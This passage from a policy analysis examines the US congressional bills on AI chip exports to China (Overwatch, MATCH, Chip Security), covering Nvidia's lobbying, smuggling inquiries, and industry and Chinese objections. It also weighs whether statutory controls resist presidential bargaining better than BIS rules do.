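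The backlash explanation fits the AI Overwatch Act best, because the act covers the same product, the finished chip, and stops the president from repeating the H200 decision with a more advanced chip. The explanation fits the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act less well. The gaps in allied countries' controls that the MATCH Act targets and the smuggling that the Chip Security Act targets both existed before the concessions, so Congress would have had reasons to pass both measures even if no licensed H20 or H200 had ever reached China.

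In 2025, after Washington had reopened H20 sales, Nvidia led a lobbying effort with White House support to strip the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip-export measure, from the annual defence bill. Opposition to the concessions was therefore not enough to get a chip measure through Congress that year.

Some of the difference in 2026 came before any scandal. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported on 15 July that the Overwatch Act was in the Senate's version of the defence bill, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described plans to include all three. But Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version that month in protest at the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The final text still had to be negotiated,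 which gave Nvidia and its allies another chance to have the chip measures removed.

Inquiries into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, followed. American prosecutors are examining whether the company helped smuggle Nvidia products into China, which it denies, and lawmakers wanted to know whether Nvidia's leaders had knowingly assisted. Huang, who had by then returned as chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China, but denied having shared sensitive information.

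Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, endorsed the chip measures that day for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Nvidia's opposition had also weakened. Banks complained at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it.

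So the concessions gave Congress a motive, at least for the Overwatch Act, and the Megaspeed inquiries helped it overcome the remaining resistance. This weakens the claim that loosening corrects itself, because the timing of the inquiries relative to the H200 decision was a coincidence. Another government that relaxed its chip controls could not count on a smuggling investigation to persuade its legislature a year later.

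The backlash did not reverse the concession either. None of the three bills, as reported, bans the H200. Together, the bills would leave H200 sales to BIS, subject to a review period, while restricting better chips and the machines China needs to make its own.

### Objections from industry and Beijing

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a group of trade associations that wrote to congressional leaders on 3 September 2026. They argued that compulsory tracking would strengthen "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". Anthropic did not join the wider industry campaign against the bills, according to Roll Call.

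Some evidence supports the objection. Chinese regulators had already alleged security risks in the H20, and an American law that puts tracking in every advanced chip would give them a very strong argument. If Chinese buyers turn away from Nvidia as a result, the case for using chip sales to hold back Huawei would weaken further. But Beijing restricted the H20 and the H200 without any such law, so tracking may do more to justify its existing policy than to change it. Customers in Europe or the Gulf, who have had no reason to refuse American chips, are a more serious worry for the industry.

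The trade associations also said that the MATCH Act would harm American diplomacy. Dutch and European objections to the bill support that claim, although the White House has tried to stay out of the dispute. A senior European official quoted by 葉 said the White House had told Europeans that the bill was purely the work of Congress.

China's embassy in Washington said in July that the bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and that China firmly rejected them. That was before the MATCH Act was softened and before the November rule on remote access, which China's Commerce Ministry condemned separately. It is unclear from these statements whether Beijing would retaliate. The question is urgent because the truce's main terms expire on 10 January 2027, perhaps within weeks of Trump signing the bill.

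### Is a law harder to trade away?

BIS can drop its own rules with little formal process, as it did with the Affiliates Rule and the AI Diffusion Rule. The president would need majorities in both houses to repeal a ban that Congress has written into law, which should make Beijing less likely to ask for repeal.

In the earlier invented bargaining example, pressure that cost Beijing 5 was worthwhile because it brought a 40% chance of a concession worth 20, an expected gain of 8. Suppose that a law now stands in the way, and that Congress would agree to repeal it one time in four. The expected gain falls to

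0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2

and pressure no longer pays.

A statute protects a control this well only if the president has to enforce it. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or close it by January 2025, but Trump used executive orders to delay enforcement for most of that year. The export bills would also leave much to the executive. Commerce would write the tracking rules, decide whether an ally's controls were good enough and grant permission to service machines. Sjoerdsma plans to ask the administration not to enforce the MATCH Act, which suggests that he expects enforcement to be negotiable.

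The Blackwell ban is also guaranteed for only a short time. If it took effect at the end of December 2026, its minimum term would end at the end of June 2028, nearly seven months before Trump leaves office. Beijing could wait, and Trump could offer in 2027 to let the ban lapse the following year. A fixed date might even make that deal easier, because neither side would need Congress to act.

A ban that the president cannot lift also has drawbacks for Washington. The president could not offer to end it in exchange for rare earths or anything else, and if Huawei caught up with Blackwell before the ban ended, BIS could not adjust the limit as a sliding scale would require. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that Huawei is unlikely to catch up within 18 months.

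Writing some controls into law could also put more pressure on the others. The three bills cover finished chips, remote access and chipmaking machines. The control on loose HBM, most foundry checks and the decision to put CXMT on the Entity List would still rest on BIS rules. If Beijing concludes that Congress has put Blackwell chips and lithography machines out of reach, it has more reason to concentrate on what Trump can still grant alone, including the HBM concession it has already asked for.
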